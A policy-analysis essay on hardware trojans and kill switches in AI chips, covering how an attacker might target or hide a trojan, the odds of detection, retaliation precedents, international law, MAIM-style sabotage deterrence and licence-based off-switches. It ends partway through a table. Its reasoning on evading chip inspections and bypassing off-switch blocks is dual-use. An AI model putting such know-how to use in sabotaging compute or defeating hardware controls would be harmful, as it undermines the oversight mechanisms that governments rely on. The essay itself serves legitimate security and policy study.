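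An American attacker would do best to put the trojan in an export version, since few of those chips would end up in American data centres. However, designers often make an export version by switching off parts of a standard chip. If only the exported silicon were altered, an inspector could compare it with the standard product and find the difference. China also has good reason to inspect the chips, given its suspicions about the H20, and the attacker would gain nothing from a trojan in chips that China refuses to import.

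The route by which Nvidia's H200 chips reach China would make a buyer nervous. Under the terms described in Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, TSMC makes the chips, Nvidia sends them to the United States for inspection, and only then can they go to China. American officials could in principle have clean chips replaced with altered ones while they are in the United States, though nothing suggests that they have. Chinese engineers could test for this by comparing the inspected chips with smuggled H200s.

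Selective attacks also depend on knowing where the chips are, and chips often change hands. Smugglers, resellers and cloud companies could all give the wrong user access to an altered chip. Stan cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia has told its cloud partners to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to customers outside China under new contracts. A data centre that serves Chinese developers may therefore serve many others, and a trigger aimed at the whole data centre would affect them all.

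#### Why aiming the trigger doesn't hide the trojan

Putting a trojan in every chip makes discovery more likely, though it seems to avoid these problems if the attacker can choose its targets later. Inspectors look for the extra circuit, which is in every copy whether or not the attacker intends to trigger it there. As an illustration, suppose that ten laboratories each inspect one randomly chosen chip, with a 10 per cent chance of recognising the trojan if it is present. If every chip is altered, the chance that at least one laboratory finds the trojan is 65 per cent, even if the attacker plans to disable only 5 per cent of the chips. Altering only that 5 per cent reduces the chance to about 5 per cent.

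Discovery would also harm the attacker as much as if it had planned to trigger every chip. Its own data centres would contain the same circuit, and another state that learned the trigger might be able to use it against them. Fudan's access cards illustrate this risk, because one hidden key worked on every card of the model.

Using the trojan against one target would reveal it to everyone else, so even a targeted attack would create distrust of the attacker's own chips. Suppose, for illustration, that the attacker would lose six months of computing if all the chips failed and three months from distrust alone, and that discovery is twice as likely as use. To make up for these losses, a trojan triggered everywhere must gain the attacker at least 6 + 2 × 3 = 12 months when used. One triggered only at chosen targets must still gain 3 + 2 × 3 = 9 months, so targeting reduces the attacker's losses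 by only a quarter.

Beijing may eventually have less need to choose between these forms. If Chinese companies stop using Nvidia's chips at home and abroad, a trojan in every Nvidia chip would mostly affect China's rivals, even without a second version of the product or a targeted trigger. It would still be as easy to find as any other fleet-wide trojan, but China would lose much less computing when someone found it.

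## What retaliation the attacker should expect

A trojan could be expected to cause blowback for the attacker even if nobody punished the attacker for it. A government that blamed the attacker might add expulsions, sanctions or worse. These count towards the penalties in the balance, Ld after discovery and Lu after use. The response would depend on whether the trojan was still unused, had been stealing data, or had just disabled the victim's computing. No government is publicly known to have faced any of these situations with AI chips, but since 2020 the United States has dealt with intrusions that resemble the first two.

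### SolarWinds, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

The SolarWinds operation is the closest of these to a fleet-wide trojan. Russian spies hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed those updates. The spies then broke into only a small fraction of those customers, including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, according to Nextgov's *The Hack Roundup* (2021).

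The security company FireEye exposed the operation in December 2020. Four months later, the United States expelled at least ten Russians, sanctioned six technology companies and barred American financial institutions from buying new rouble bonds from the Russian state (MSSP Alert, *U.S. Sanctions Russia*). These measures were only partly a response to SolarWinds, since they also punished Russia for interfering in the 2020 election. The law firm Mayer Brown (2021) called the sanctions "relatively limited". President Biden had told President Putin that they were coming, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021).

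There may also have been a secret response, since Biden's national security adviser had promised to use tools "seen and unseen". But Russia's spies carried on. In October 2021 Microsoft reported that the same group had targeted more than 140 technology resellers and service providers since May.

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, is the best precedent for an unused kill switch. In February 2024 American agencies said that the group had entered the networks of energy, water, transport and communications companies, in some cases at least five years earlier. They believed it was preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis. The FBI removed the group's malware from hundreds of small routers under a court order, and the agencies published advice on how to find the intruders. There were no known sanctions specifically over Volt Typhoon, although the U.S. Treasury sanctioned a Chinese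 company in January 2025 over a different group, Flax Typhoon.

Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, broke into at least nine American telecoms companies to spy, and collected audio and data from senior figures, including Donald Trump, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Sanctions Chinese Entities for Telecoms, Treasury Hacks*. On 17 January 2025, three days before Biden left office, the Treasury sanctioned one Sichuan company over the campaign.

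The Trump administration then planned to sanction China's Ministry of State Security but halted the plan to protect a trade truce, according to a Financial Times report cited in NDTV's *US Halted Plans To Sanction Chinese Spy Agency To Maintain Trade Truce* (2025). It also shelved a ban on China Telecom's American operations and limits on Chinese equipment for US data centres, according to The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) attributes this restraint to China's economic leverage over the United States.

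On this record, a state caught spying can expect slow and fairly mild punishment, especially if the victim needs its trade. A state caught with unused access to infrastructure may face even less. But an unused trojan would probably draw a stronger response than Volt Typhoon did, because the owners of altered accelerators would have to replace them, while Volt Typhoon's victims could remove the intruders and keep their equipment.

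#### Responses to sabotage

Governments have punished sabotage more severely than spying, but the difference is smaller than one might expect. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence spread the destructive program NotPetya through updates to Ukrainian accounting software. The program also crippled companies far from Ukraine, and the White House later estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. The United States and its allies publicly blamed Russia in February 2018. Washington imposed sanctions the next month and charged six Russian officers in 2020.

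Iran didn't go to war over Stuxnet either, though many analysts think its later cyberattacks on American banks and Saudi Aramco were partly retaliation. In May 2019, Israel did bomb a Gaza building that it said Hamas was using for cyberattacks, but the two sides were already exchanging fire that weekend.

None of these attacks came close to disabling most of a rival's AI computing. Buyers are spending so much on AI chips and data centres that a successful kill switch could do tens of times as much damage as NotPetya. The mild responses to smaller attacks are therefore weak evidence about Lu.

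### A ladder of likely responses

The table gives rough judgements for a case in which the victim is a major power that is confident it knows who was responsible. "Likely" means a chance above 50 per cent, "possible" 10 to 50 per cent, and "unlikely" below 10 per cent.

| Response | Unused trojan found | Trojan had stolen data | Trojan disabled computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expulsions and indictments | Likely | Likely | Likely |
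| Sanctions on individuals and companies | Possible | Likely | Likely |
| Sanctions on major banks or whole industries | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
| Export bans, and bans on the attacker's products | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Counter-sabotage | Possible | Possible | Likely |
| Armed force | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible in peacetime, likely in a war |

Indictments are more likely for an unused trojan than they were for Volt Typhoon because prosecutors could look for suspects on the companies' access lists. However, charges against people who stay abroad do the attacker little harm.

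Trade bans could cost much more, and governments impose them on suspicion alone, as they did with Huawei. Mayer Brown noted in April 2021 that the US government was also considering new powers to restrict purchases of Russian technology. Three years later, the government used those powers to ban sales of software from Kaspersky, the Russian security company, without publishing evidence of a deliberate backdoor.

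The same measures would hurt some attackers more than others. The United States already denies China the best accelerators, so it has less left to withhold from China, although it could block weaker chips and more chipmaking equipment. If the United States were the attacker, China could cut off rare earths and exclude more American suppliers. In 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from Micron, an American company, citing security risks. European governments might also turn away from American cloud companies. Taiwan would have most to fear from the United States, its protector, which could retaliate without sanctions by delaying arms sales.

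### When a shutdown becomes an armed attack

International law affects which responses a victim can justify. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), edited by the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, is the best-known attempt to apply existing law to cyber operations. An international group of experts wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, but no state has to follow it.

The experts count a cyber operation as a use of force, which the UN Charter generally prohibits, if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that would count as one. To judge this, they consider how severe, immediate and direct the effects are, whether the operation has a military character, and several other factors. An armed attack is a graver use of force, and it gives the victim the right to defend itself with force.

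The experts considered an operation an armed attack if it seriously injures or kills a number of people, or causes significant damage to property. They did not count spying, theft or brief interruptions to non-essential services as armed attacks. They disagreed about operations that cause enormous economic harm without physical damage, such as one that crashes a major stock exchange.

A kill switch that killed many patients by stopping data centres their hospitals relied on would probably pass the test. But most hospital records run on ordinary processors, and staff can often fall back on older methods. The victim state would also have to show that the shutdown caused the deaths. After a ransomware attack on a hospital in Düsseldorf in 2020, ambulance staff took a seriously ill woman to another city, where she died. Prosecutors concluded that she would probably have died anyway.

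The experts disagreed about cases like a shutdown that hit only banks. States disagree too. In 2019 France said a cyber operation could be an armed attack if it caused considerable economic damage. The same year, the Dutch government said it could not rule out treating an operation with a very serious economic effect as a use of force.

An attack on military computing would be the most dangerous. Even if nobody died at once, the loss of AI systems for intelligence or air defence could leave a country open to attack, and its leaders might retaliate without waiting to see whether a missile strike followed. The United States would also find force easier to justify than many governments, because it holds that any illegal use of force can trigger the right to self-defence.

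Permanent damage would strengthen the victim's case. When discussing wartime attacks, most of the Tallinn experts treated a loss of function as damage if the owner had to replace physical parts. That is a different legal question, but a government with millions of permanently disabled accelerators would surely make the same argument. A reversible payload would reduce this risk, but it would also delay the rival by fewer months.

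An unused trojan is normally not an armed attack, but its trigger affects how the law applies. The experts compare a hidden program that will activate itself under likely conditions to a naval mine in a shipping lane, which can already count as an imminent attack. They regard a program that waits for a remote command as a future capability, unless its owner has decided to use it. By that reasoning, a trojan programmed to disable military computers on a set date would give its victim a much stronger legal case for striking first than one that waited for an outside signal.

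### Promises not to hide harmful functions

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for peacetime. One is that states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of the supply chain and seek to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions". Another is that they should not knowingly damage other countries' critical infrastructure through cyber operations. The General Assembly then called on all states to be guided by the group's report.

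A second UN report, in 2021, recommended measures to prohibit people from putting harmful hidden functions into products. In July 2025 UN members agreed to create a permanent forum on cyber security, but the norms remained voluntary and the UN gained no power to inspect chips or punish offenders.

China made its own proposal, the Global Initiative on Data Security, in September 2020, while Washington was urging other countries to exclude Chinese technology. Under the initiative, companies should not install backdoors in their products to obtain data illegally or to control users' systems, and states should oppose cyber operations that damage other countries' critical infrastructure or steal important data. The backdoor clause applies to suppliers, so it would not cover a spy who altered a mask at a foreign foundry. The word "illegally" also leaves room for spying that a country's own law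 allows.

There is little sign that these commitments have restrained anyone. Russia had agreed to the 2015 norms before it tampered with SolarWinds' updates and the Ukrainian accounting software. The CIA reportedly kept its stake in Crypto AG, whose machines it had rigged, until 2018. Volt Typhoon's intrusions are hard to reconcile with China's initiative, although Beijing denies responsibility. States may have avoided other operations because of the norms, but there is no public evidence of that.

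A narrower promise may have had more effect. In September 2015, while the US government was openly considering sanctions, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. FireEye found far fewer Chinese intrusions the next year. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, before the agreement, and the threat of sanctions and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces could explain much of it. American officials later accused China of breaking its promise.

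### How a discovery could escalate

A government that finds an unused trojan can't easily tell why it was planted. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan argues that states break into one another's networks partly for defensive reasons, but that the target may see the intrusion as preparation for an attack. A fleet-wide trojan would look especially threatening because the attacker could hardly claim to need access to millions of chips to collect intelligence. If investigators found a kill switch during a blockade of Taiwan, the victim might conclude that an invasion was days away, even if engineers had planted the trojan years earlier with no date in mind.

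American officials made a similar mistake in February 1998. They detected intrusions into military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, and some suspected the Iraqi government. The hackers were two Californian teenagers and an Israeli.

Whether fear leads to violence depends on what else the victim can do. Suppose the victim puts the chance of an imminent attack at p. A response that costs K and would avoid a loss of A makes sense only if

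p > K / A

Suppose, for illustration, that disconnecting the most important machines would do the victim 2 units of harm but prevent 40 units of harm from an attack. The victim should then disconnect them if the chance of attack is above 5 per cent. A military strike that would prevent the same harm but do the victim 30 units of harm would be worthwhile only if the chance was above 75 per cent. If disconnecting the machines had already reduced the possible harm to 10 units, the strike would do the victim more harm than it could prevent, even if the attack was certain. Clean chips in reserve therefore make a panicked strike less likely. But the attacker may mistake the disconnection for preparation for war, or use the trojan before more machines go offline.

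Some evidence suggests leaders would be cautious. When the SolarWinds hack came to light, Senator Dick Durbin called it "virtually a declaration of war", but the United States publicly responded with expulsions and sanctions. In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack with the same effects. But a survey can't reproduce the pressure on a president whose military computers might stop at any moment.

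#### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but it isn't clear that a chip trojan would qualify. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the channel as being for "AI-related incidents", which could include the failure of a data centre. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described it more narrowly, as a way for each government to warn the other of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). His examples before the summit included uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026) points out that the White House document doesn't say which incidents count or who will run the channel.

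In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divides possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. A trojan fits neither category well, because it is a deliberate attack on AI hardware that doesn't need to use AI. Paul Triolo, an adviser on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first need rules requiring their big AI companies to report serious incidents. To cover trojans, those rules would have to include chip designers and cloud operators.

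The state that planted a trojan would probably deny it on any hotline, but the victim could still use the hotline to explain that it was disconnecting machines for safety and not preparing to attack. This would help only if the other side answered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Bessent said Trump and Xi also agreed in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That could prevent an automatic counter-attack when chips fail, but the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

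## Whether a hidden trojan can deter a rival AI project

A state might plant a trojan mainly to threaten its use. If a rival came close to building an AI system powerful enough to dominate everyone else, the state could warn that it would disable the rival's chips unless the work stopped. A successful threat would be valuable even if the state never carried it out, but V, the gain from use, does not include that value.

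The best-known version of this idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy.

### What MAIM proposes

The argument starts from superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A state that alone had it might develop weapons that could overcome nuclear deterrence, or it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Its rivals couldn't rely on promises of good behaviour, so they would threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The main warning sign would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and a small lead quickly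 grows.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, again argue that such sabotage would work, because frontier AI needs data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises an escalation ladder in which a state could start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and then physical strikes, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with covert sabotage gives the rival a chance to back down. MIRI is a research group that favours an international halt to frontier AI development.

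*Superintelligence Strategy* lists insiders tampering with chip factories among its examples of covert sabotage, which is the closest it comes to discussing chip trojans. It presents this as something a state might do after its spies had found a dangerous project, and it doesn't propose hiding functions in chips years in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja go slightly further, writing that military cyber units have a mandate to prepare disruptions of a rival's technology even when the stakes are low. That could include implants placed beforehand, although they don't mention any.

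The hardware measures the paper proposes are public, such as chips that check their location and switch themselves off in the wrong country. They are meant to stop smuggling, but Kellerman objects in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that they would also give Washington a great deal of power over other countries.

MAIM also requires AI projects to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* lists related measures, drawn mainly from the original paper. Data centres would be in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and their operators would not use the highest level of security, so that rivals could observe their work and cyberattacks would still succeed.

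A hidden trojan fits MAIM badly, because MAIM depends on each side knowing that its projects are vulnerable and agreeing to leave them that way, whereas a victim that learned of a trojan would try to remove it. The trojan's discovery could also damage MAIM's later stages, in which rivals would check on each other partly through functions in the chips. Beijing already suspected hidden functions in Nvidia's H20 even though no one had found a trojan, and it would be even less likely to accept a foreign monitoring feature if one were found.

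### How sure the rival would have to be

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that even a credible threat of sabotage would deter a determined state. Their reason, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, is that a state that gives in loses its AI programme, just as it would if the sabotage happened. MIRI adds that sabotage would probably only delay the programme, because developers can restore a saved model and rebuild.

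A short calculation gives an idea of how much this matters. Let W be what the rival would gain from a successful project and c the cost of attempting it. If saboteurs strike, the rival still gets a share r of the gain by finishing late, and it may suffer a further punishment, X. If it puts the chance of sabotage at b, it can expect going ahead to bring

(1 − b)W + b(rW − X) − c

If stopping brings nothing, the threat deters the rival only when

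b > (W − c) / [(1 − r)W + X]

The table assumes that the attempt costs a tenth of the prize. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Effect of the sabotage | r | X | Chance of sabotage that would deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends the project | 0 | 0 | Above 90% |
| Delays it and halves its value | 0.5 | 0 | Even certainty is not enough |
| Ends the project, with a punishment as large as the prize | 0 | W | Above 45% |
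| Delays it and halves its value, with the same punishment | 0.5 | W | Above 60% |

The figures rise if the rival fears that others will pull ahead when it stops, because it then also loses something by stopping. They fall if the race is so close that finishing late is worth almost nothing.

A kill switch in the rival's chips would delay it by perhaps a year or more if it disabled all of them, and by much less if the government gave the project priority for clean chips. On its own, the kill switch would therefore deter only a rival for whom a few months were decisive. Most of the deterrence would have to come from X, the threat of something worse, which a state can make without a trojan. MIRI makes the same criticism of MAIM generally. If sabotage can't reliably deny the rival its goal, the deterrer has to rely on punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

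Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if the rival keeps going. The threat might lead the rival to avoid the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, and to spend money on protection instead of research. This defence is reasonable for a threat the rival knows about, but a secret trojan has neither effect.

### Why proof destroys the threat

Nuclear powers can advertise their weapons because an enemy that knows about a missile still can't do much to stop it. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Lindsay and Gartzke explain that states usually have to hide cyber weapons, since a rival that learns of one can repair or reconfigure the system it attacks. They conclude that such weapons are "better used than threatened". In *The Cyber Commitment Problem and the Destabilization of Nuclear Deterrence*, they call this difficulty the cyber commitment problem, meaning that a state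 can't make a convincing threat without giving away the means of carrying it out.

In the 1980s the United States had a similar secret, a project called Canopy Wing that looked for ways to disrupt the Soviet high command's communications in a war. James Hall, an American soldier who spied for East Germany, passed on documents about it, which gave Moscow the chance to fix the weaknesses. Before the leak the project could not have deterred Soviet leaders, because they didn't know about it, and afterwards it was much less likely to work. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates the same problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, but has not yet told anybody.

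Simply announcing the trojan wouldn't solve this, because a state without one could make the same claim. Suppose, for illustration, that the rival at first thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its chips contain a trojan. It expects a state with a trojan to announce it only 20 per cent of the time, since doing so puts the trojan at risk, and a state without one to bluff 10 per cent of the time. After hearing the claim, the rival should put the chance at just under 10 per cent. To bring that figure near the levels in the table, the state would have to disable some chips in front of witnesses or say where the circuit is, and either would give inspectors what they need to find the trojan.

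Threatening also removes the attacker's best protection, the difficulty of proving who planted the trojan. Even an anonymous threat has to include a demand, and the demand suggests who is making it. In the earlier example, a state with a 20 per cent chance of blame faced an expected penalty of 10, but one that openly claimed the trojan would face the full 50.

Secrecy can also make a crisis more dangerous. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) warn that hidden cyber operations against nuclear command systems could undermine deterrence and make war more likely. One reason is that only one side would know about the operation, so the two sides would disagree about who was stronger. A state that had planted a chip trojan might take a hard line, believing it could stop the rival's project at any moment, while the rival saw no reason to give way.

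### When revealing a secret weapon pays

States sometimes reveal secret capabilities. The dilemma in *Conceal or Reveal?* is that a rival may counter a capability it knows about but won't be impressed by one it has never heard of. Green and Long argue that in a long peacetime competition, a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could be duplicated and if it is doubtful that the rival could counter it.

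**Duplication.** A state would have less to lose by revealing a trojan if it could replace it, but a fleet-wide trojan would be very hard to replace. Investigators would go through the access records, the insiders would probably lose their positions, and any new trojan would have to pass stricter checks in the next chip generation. The United States would have the best chance of planting another, since it could approach a different American designer, and China would have the worst, since it would probably depend on a few recruits in a foreign company. If the state only wanted to delay one project, it might be able to use a cyberattack on the data centre's power or cooling instead. It could then give up the trojan, but it wouldn't have needed one to cause the delay.

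**Countermeasures.** On the day of the announcement, the victim would have no clean chips in stock, so its ability to respond would be in doubt. That doubt would fade within months as the victim isolated machines and bought new chips. Green and Long, however, are writing about competitions that last for years.

Under these conditions, a state would lose least by revealing a trojan late in a chip generation's life, when clean chips were about to replace the altered ones anyway, but the threat would also be weakest then.

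Disclosure has further drawbacks that neither condition covers. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debate the risk that disclosure spreads the technology. A state that proved it could alter the world's AI chips would show others that it was possible and perhaps how to do it. That would especially worry Washington, which has the most chips to protect. Disclosure would also be a scandal because, unlike a navy that shows off a quiet submarine, which is a lawful weapon, the state would be admitting that it tampered with products sold to its allies.

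### Hints, slow replacement and general suspicion

#### Hinting without giving details

An essay in War on the Rocks, an American website on national security, suggests that a state can show its rival one cyber weapon, accept that it will stop working, and let the rival guess how many others it has. This makes sense for software, where defenders who find a flaw in one program often learn little about flaws in another. Advanced chips come from a few designers and one main foundry, so inspectors who found a trojan in one product would go straight to the others made in the same place. Revealing one trojan to hint at more would work only if the rest had entered by a different route or could survive a determined search.

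A vaguer hint would reveal less, but it would still prompt people to search for the trojan. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that a state can gain by revealing part of a capability, because rivals may then spend money on countermeasures to something they only half understand. For a trojan, those countermeasures would include microscopes and better foundry records. If, for illustration, a hint raised the yearly chance of discovery from 5 to 15 per cent, the chance of discovery within four years would rise from about 19 to 48 per cent.

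Hendrycks and Khoja defend ambiguity in deterrence. They write that American generals have indicated they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and that no rival seems keen to find out exactly which attacks would provoke that response. But that ambiguity is about when the United States would use its nuclear weapons, and nobody doubts that it has them. A hint about a trojan is much less frightening because it leaves the rival unsure whether the weapon exists at all.

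#### Chips that take months to replace

A revealed trojan would still pose some threat while the altered chips stayed in service. It could deter an AI project only if the project depended on those chips and the trigger still worked after the victim knew about it.

The second requirement would not hold for long. If clean production took six months to restart and one quarter's output was enough for the leading developers, a government could re-equip them within about nine months of the announcement (derived from the earlier estimates). It might do so sooner with chips from other designers. The rest of the economy would stay exposed for longer, so the attacker could still threaten great harm, but it would be threatening other businesses in order to stop an AI project.

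Both sides would also know that the attacker's threat was getting weaker every month, which would push the attacker to act early. A revealed trojan would therefore be more like an ultimatum with a deadline than the lasting, stable threat that MAIM is meant to provide.

#### Suspicion without a trojan

Delaney points out that China could insert trojans or malicious code into American training runs, "or claim that they have done so". Either might leave the United States unable to trust its own models for sensitive work, and an AI lead brings little military advantage if the armed forces are afraid to use the models. A false claim is also far cheaper than a real implant and leaves nothing for inspectors to find.

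A claim that chips contain a hidden trojan would deter the project itself only if the victim took it seriously, had no practical way to check it, and had no other chips to use. The first two conditions are plausible, since a full inspection would be slow and might be inconclusive. But the United States has several chip designers, and Google already trains its main models on its own TPUs, so a developer could repeat important work on different hardware.

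China's experience with the H20 suggests that a suspicious state will change its supplier before it gives up its AI project. Beijing pushed companies towards Chinese chips but didn't slow down China's AI development. This is only one case, however, and Beijing wanted to support its own chipmakers anyway.

### Knowing when to strike

Much of the debate about MAIM concerns what would provoke an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast it with nuclear deterrence, where a missile launch is unmistakable. AI progress is gradual, so a rival could keep taking steps each too small to justify an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than MAIM's proponents admit. MIRI considers the plan to win inspections by threatening sabotage circular,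 because the threat is supposed to depend on a limit that nobody can monitor without inspections. It would prefer limits on advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing, which outsiders can see.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, recursive AI self-improvement would take months or years to produce superintelligence, enough time for rivals to notice and respond. States could also make their limits clearer through talks, and use a minor act of sabotage to show a rival that it had crossed one.

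A trojan planted in advance gives a state the means to attack but no information about when an attack is justified. A trojan with a preset date would be worse, since its designers would have to guess years beforehand when the rival would become dangerous. A kill switch also doesn't suit a policy of gradual escalation. Even a small use against one data centre could reveal the circuit in every chip, so the attacker couldn't expect to send a mild warning and keep the full threat in reserve.

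The critics also fear escalation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so fear of retaliation might deter the saboteur rather than the rival. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr sees a constant danger of pre-emptive attack under MAIM and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, propose discouraging conflict by making the AI industry better able to withstand an attack. Against a trojan, that would mean spreading important work over chips from several designers and keeping some clean chips in reserve.

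Hendrycks and Khoja say that many of these complaints are really about the race to superintelligence, which would tempt states to attack each other whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. That is a fair answer about sabotage in general, but it is weaker for a trojan planted years in advance. Someone could find the trojan before any rival was near superintelligence, and the discovery could start a crisis that the race would not have caused.

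Delaney estimates a roughly 25 per cent chance that MAIM-style threats or attacks will delay AI development by at least six months. He gets this by multiplying three personal estimates of 70, 60 and 60 per cent, which he treats as largely independent. The result covers everything from cyberattacks to missiles, so the share attributable to chip trojans must be far smaller.

### Stopping a project without a threat

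A state that wants to stop a rival's project by force doesn't need the rival to believe in the trojan beforehand. Secrecy helps, because a rival that doesn't know about the trojan has no reason to isolate its machines or buy spare chips.

In this role a fleet-wide trojan would have one clear advantage over other forms of sabotage, because it would already be in every chip of a product line and wouldn't have to spread. With a preset date it could act in all of them at once, though it wouldn't reach other designers' chips. MIRI doubts that malicious software could reach enough of a rival's machines, which differ in design and belong to different organisations. It cites Stuxnet, which it says probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have hit (Axelrod and Iliev's figures imply 20 per cent). A defender who noticed such an attack could also switch off the power before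 it spread further.

Even then, a trojan would probably only delay the rival project. MIRI's essay describes tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both projects, but the essay's author had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. A few games can't predict what real governments would do, and players have to assume how well each attack works, but the result matches estimates that a kill switch would delay the rival by months.

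A state can't use the same trojan both to deter a rival and to surprise it, because deterrence requires telling the rival enough to be believed. A trojan kept secret can't be the reason a rival never attempts a dangerous project, so an assessment of gains and losses should give it no extra value for deterrence. A state that plans to reveal its trojan can count some deterrent value, but only for the months before the rival's most important projects have clean chips, and it will certainly be blamed for planting the trojan.

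## Openly declared shutdown mechanisms compared with hidden trojans

A hidden trojan makes a poor threat, because a state that proves it has one gives the victim the means to remove it. A declared shutdown mechanism avoids this problem. It can disable a chip or a machine, and its existence is either publicly known or required by law. The best-known example is in chipmaking machines.

### Chipmaking machines that would stop after an invasion

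In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could disable TSMC's most advanced lithography machines if China invaded Taiwan. Only ASML makes these machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) to print the finest features on a chip. According to the Bangkok Post's reprint of the report, the Dutch government asked ASML about the threat of an invasion, and ASML assured officials it could switch the machines off remotely. Bloomberg's sources said ASML could do this through its regular servicing and updates.

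All the sources were anonymous. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, according to the South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had come closest to confirming the claim when he told CNN that an invasion would leave TSMC's factory "non-operable". But he could have meant only that the plants depend on foreign parts and staff. Neither company is known to have confirmed a remote switch, so its existence is plausible but unproven.

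Publicity does little to weaken this threat, because China can't inspect or modify the machines before it captures them, whereas the victim of a chip trojan already owns the chips and can inspect them. If Chinese troops seized the plants before anyone sent the shutdown signal, engineers could cut the network connection, but they would still lack ASML's spare parts. Bloomberg's sources said the machines quickly stop working without those parts, so Beijing could expect the plants to stop even if it didn't believe in the switch.

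The threat is also credible because an invasion would probably halt production anyway, so the defenders would lose little by carrying it out. But it can deter only an invader that wants working chip plants.

### How a licence-based off-switch would work

No such arrangement is publicly known for AI accelerators, but researchers have proposed some. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, starts from the difficulty that a smuggled chip in a shielded building with no internet connection would never receive a command to stop. His design therefore works like a dead man's switch, and the chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission to run:

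1. A small circuit in the chip, called a security block, generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner. The authoriser might be a national regulator or a group of countries.
2. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key, which produces a licence valid for that number only.
3. The block checks the signature with a matching public key built into its circuitry. If the signature is genuine, the block increases its usage allowance.
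4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When none is left, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

The random numbers prevent an owner from reusing an old licence. With 128-bit numbers, the chance that a new one repeats any of several trillion earlier ones is about 1 in 10²⁵ or less. The owner also can't get the secret key by taking the chip apart, because only the authoriser has it.

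Petrie would put thousands of these blocks in every chip and give each a simple but essential job, such as directing data from one part of the chip to another. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. An owner who wanted to defeat the mechanism would have to bypass the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. Suppose, for illustration, that the owner had a 99.9 per cent chance of bypassing each block and needed to bypass them all. The chance of success would be about 37 per cent with 1,000 blocks and about 1 in 22,000 with 10,000.

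That calculation assumes that each block fails independently. A single flaw in the shared design could defeat every block at once, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs, including some that use no cryptography. His paper describes a concept and doesn't test a manufactured chip.

### Location checks, usage limits and shutdown

Public debate often treats every control on a chip as a kill switch. The controls differ in whether they can stop the chip.

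| Control | What it does | Can it stop the chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Shows roughly where the chip is | No |
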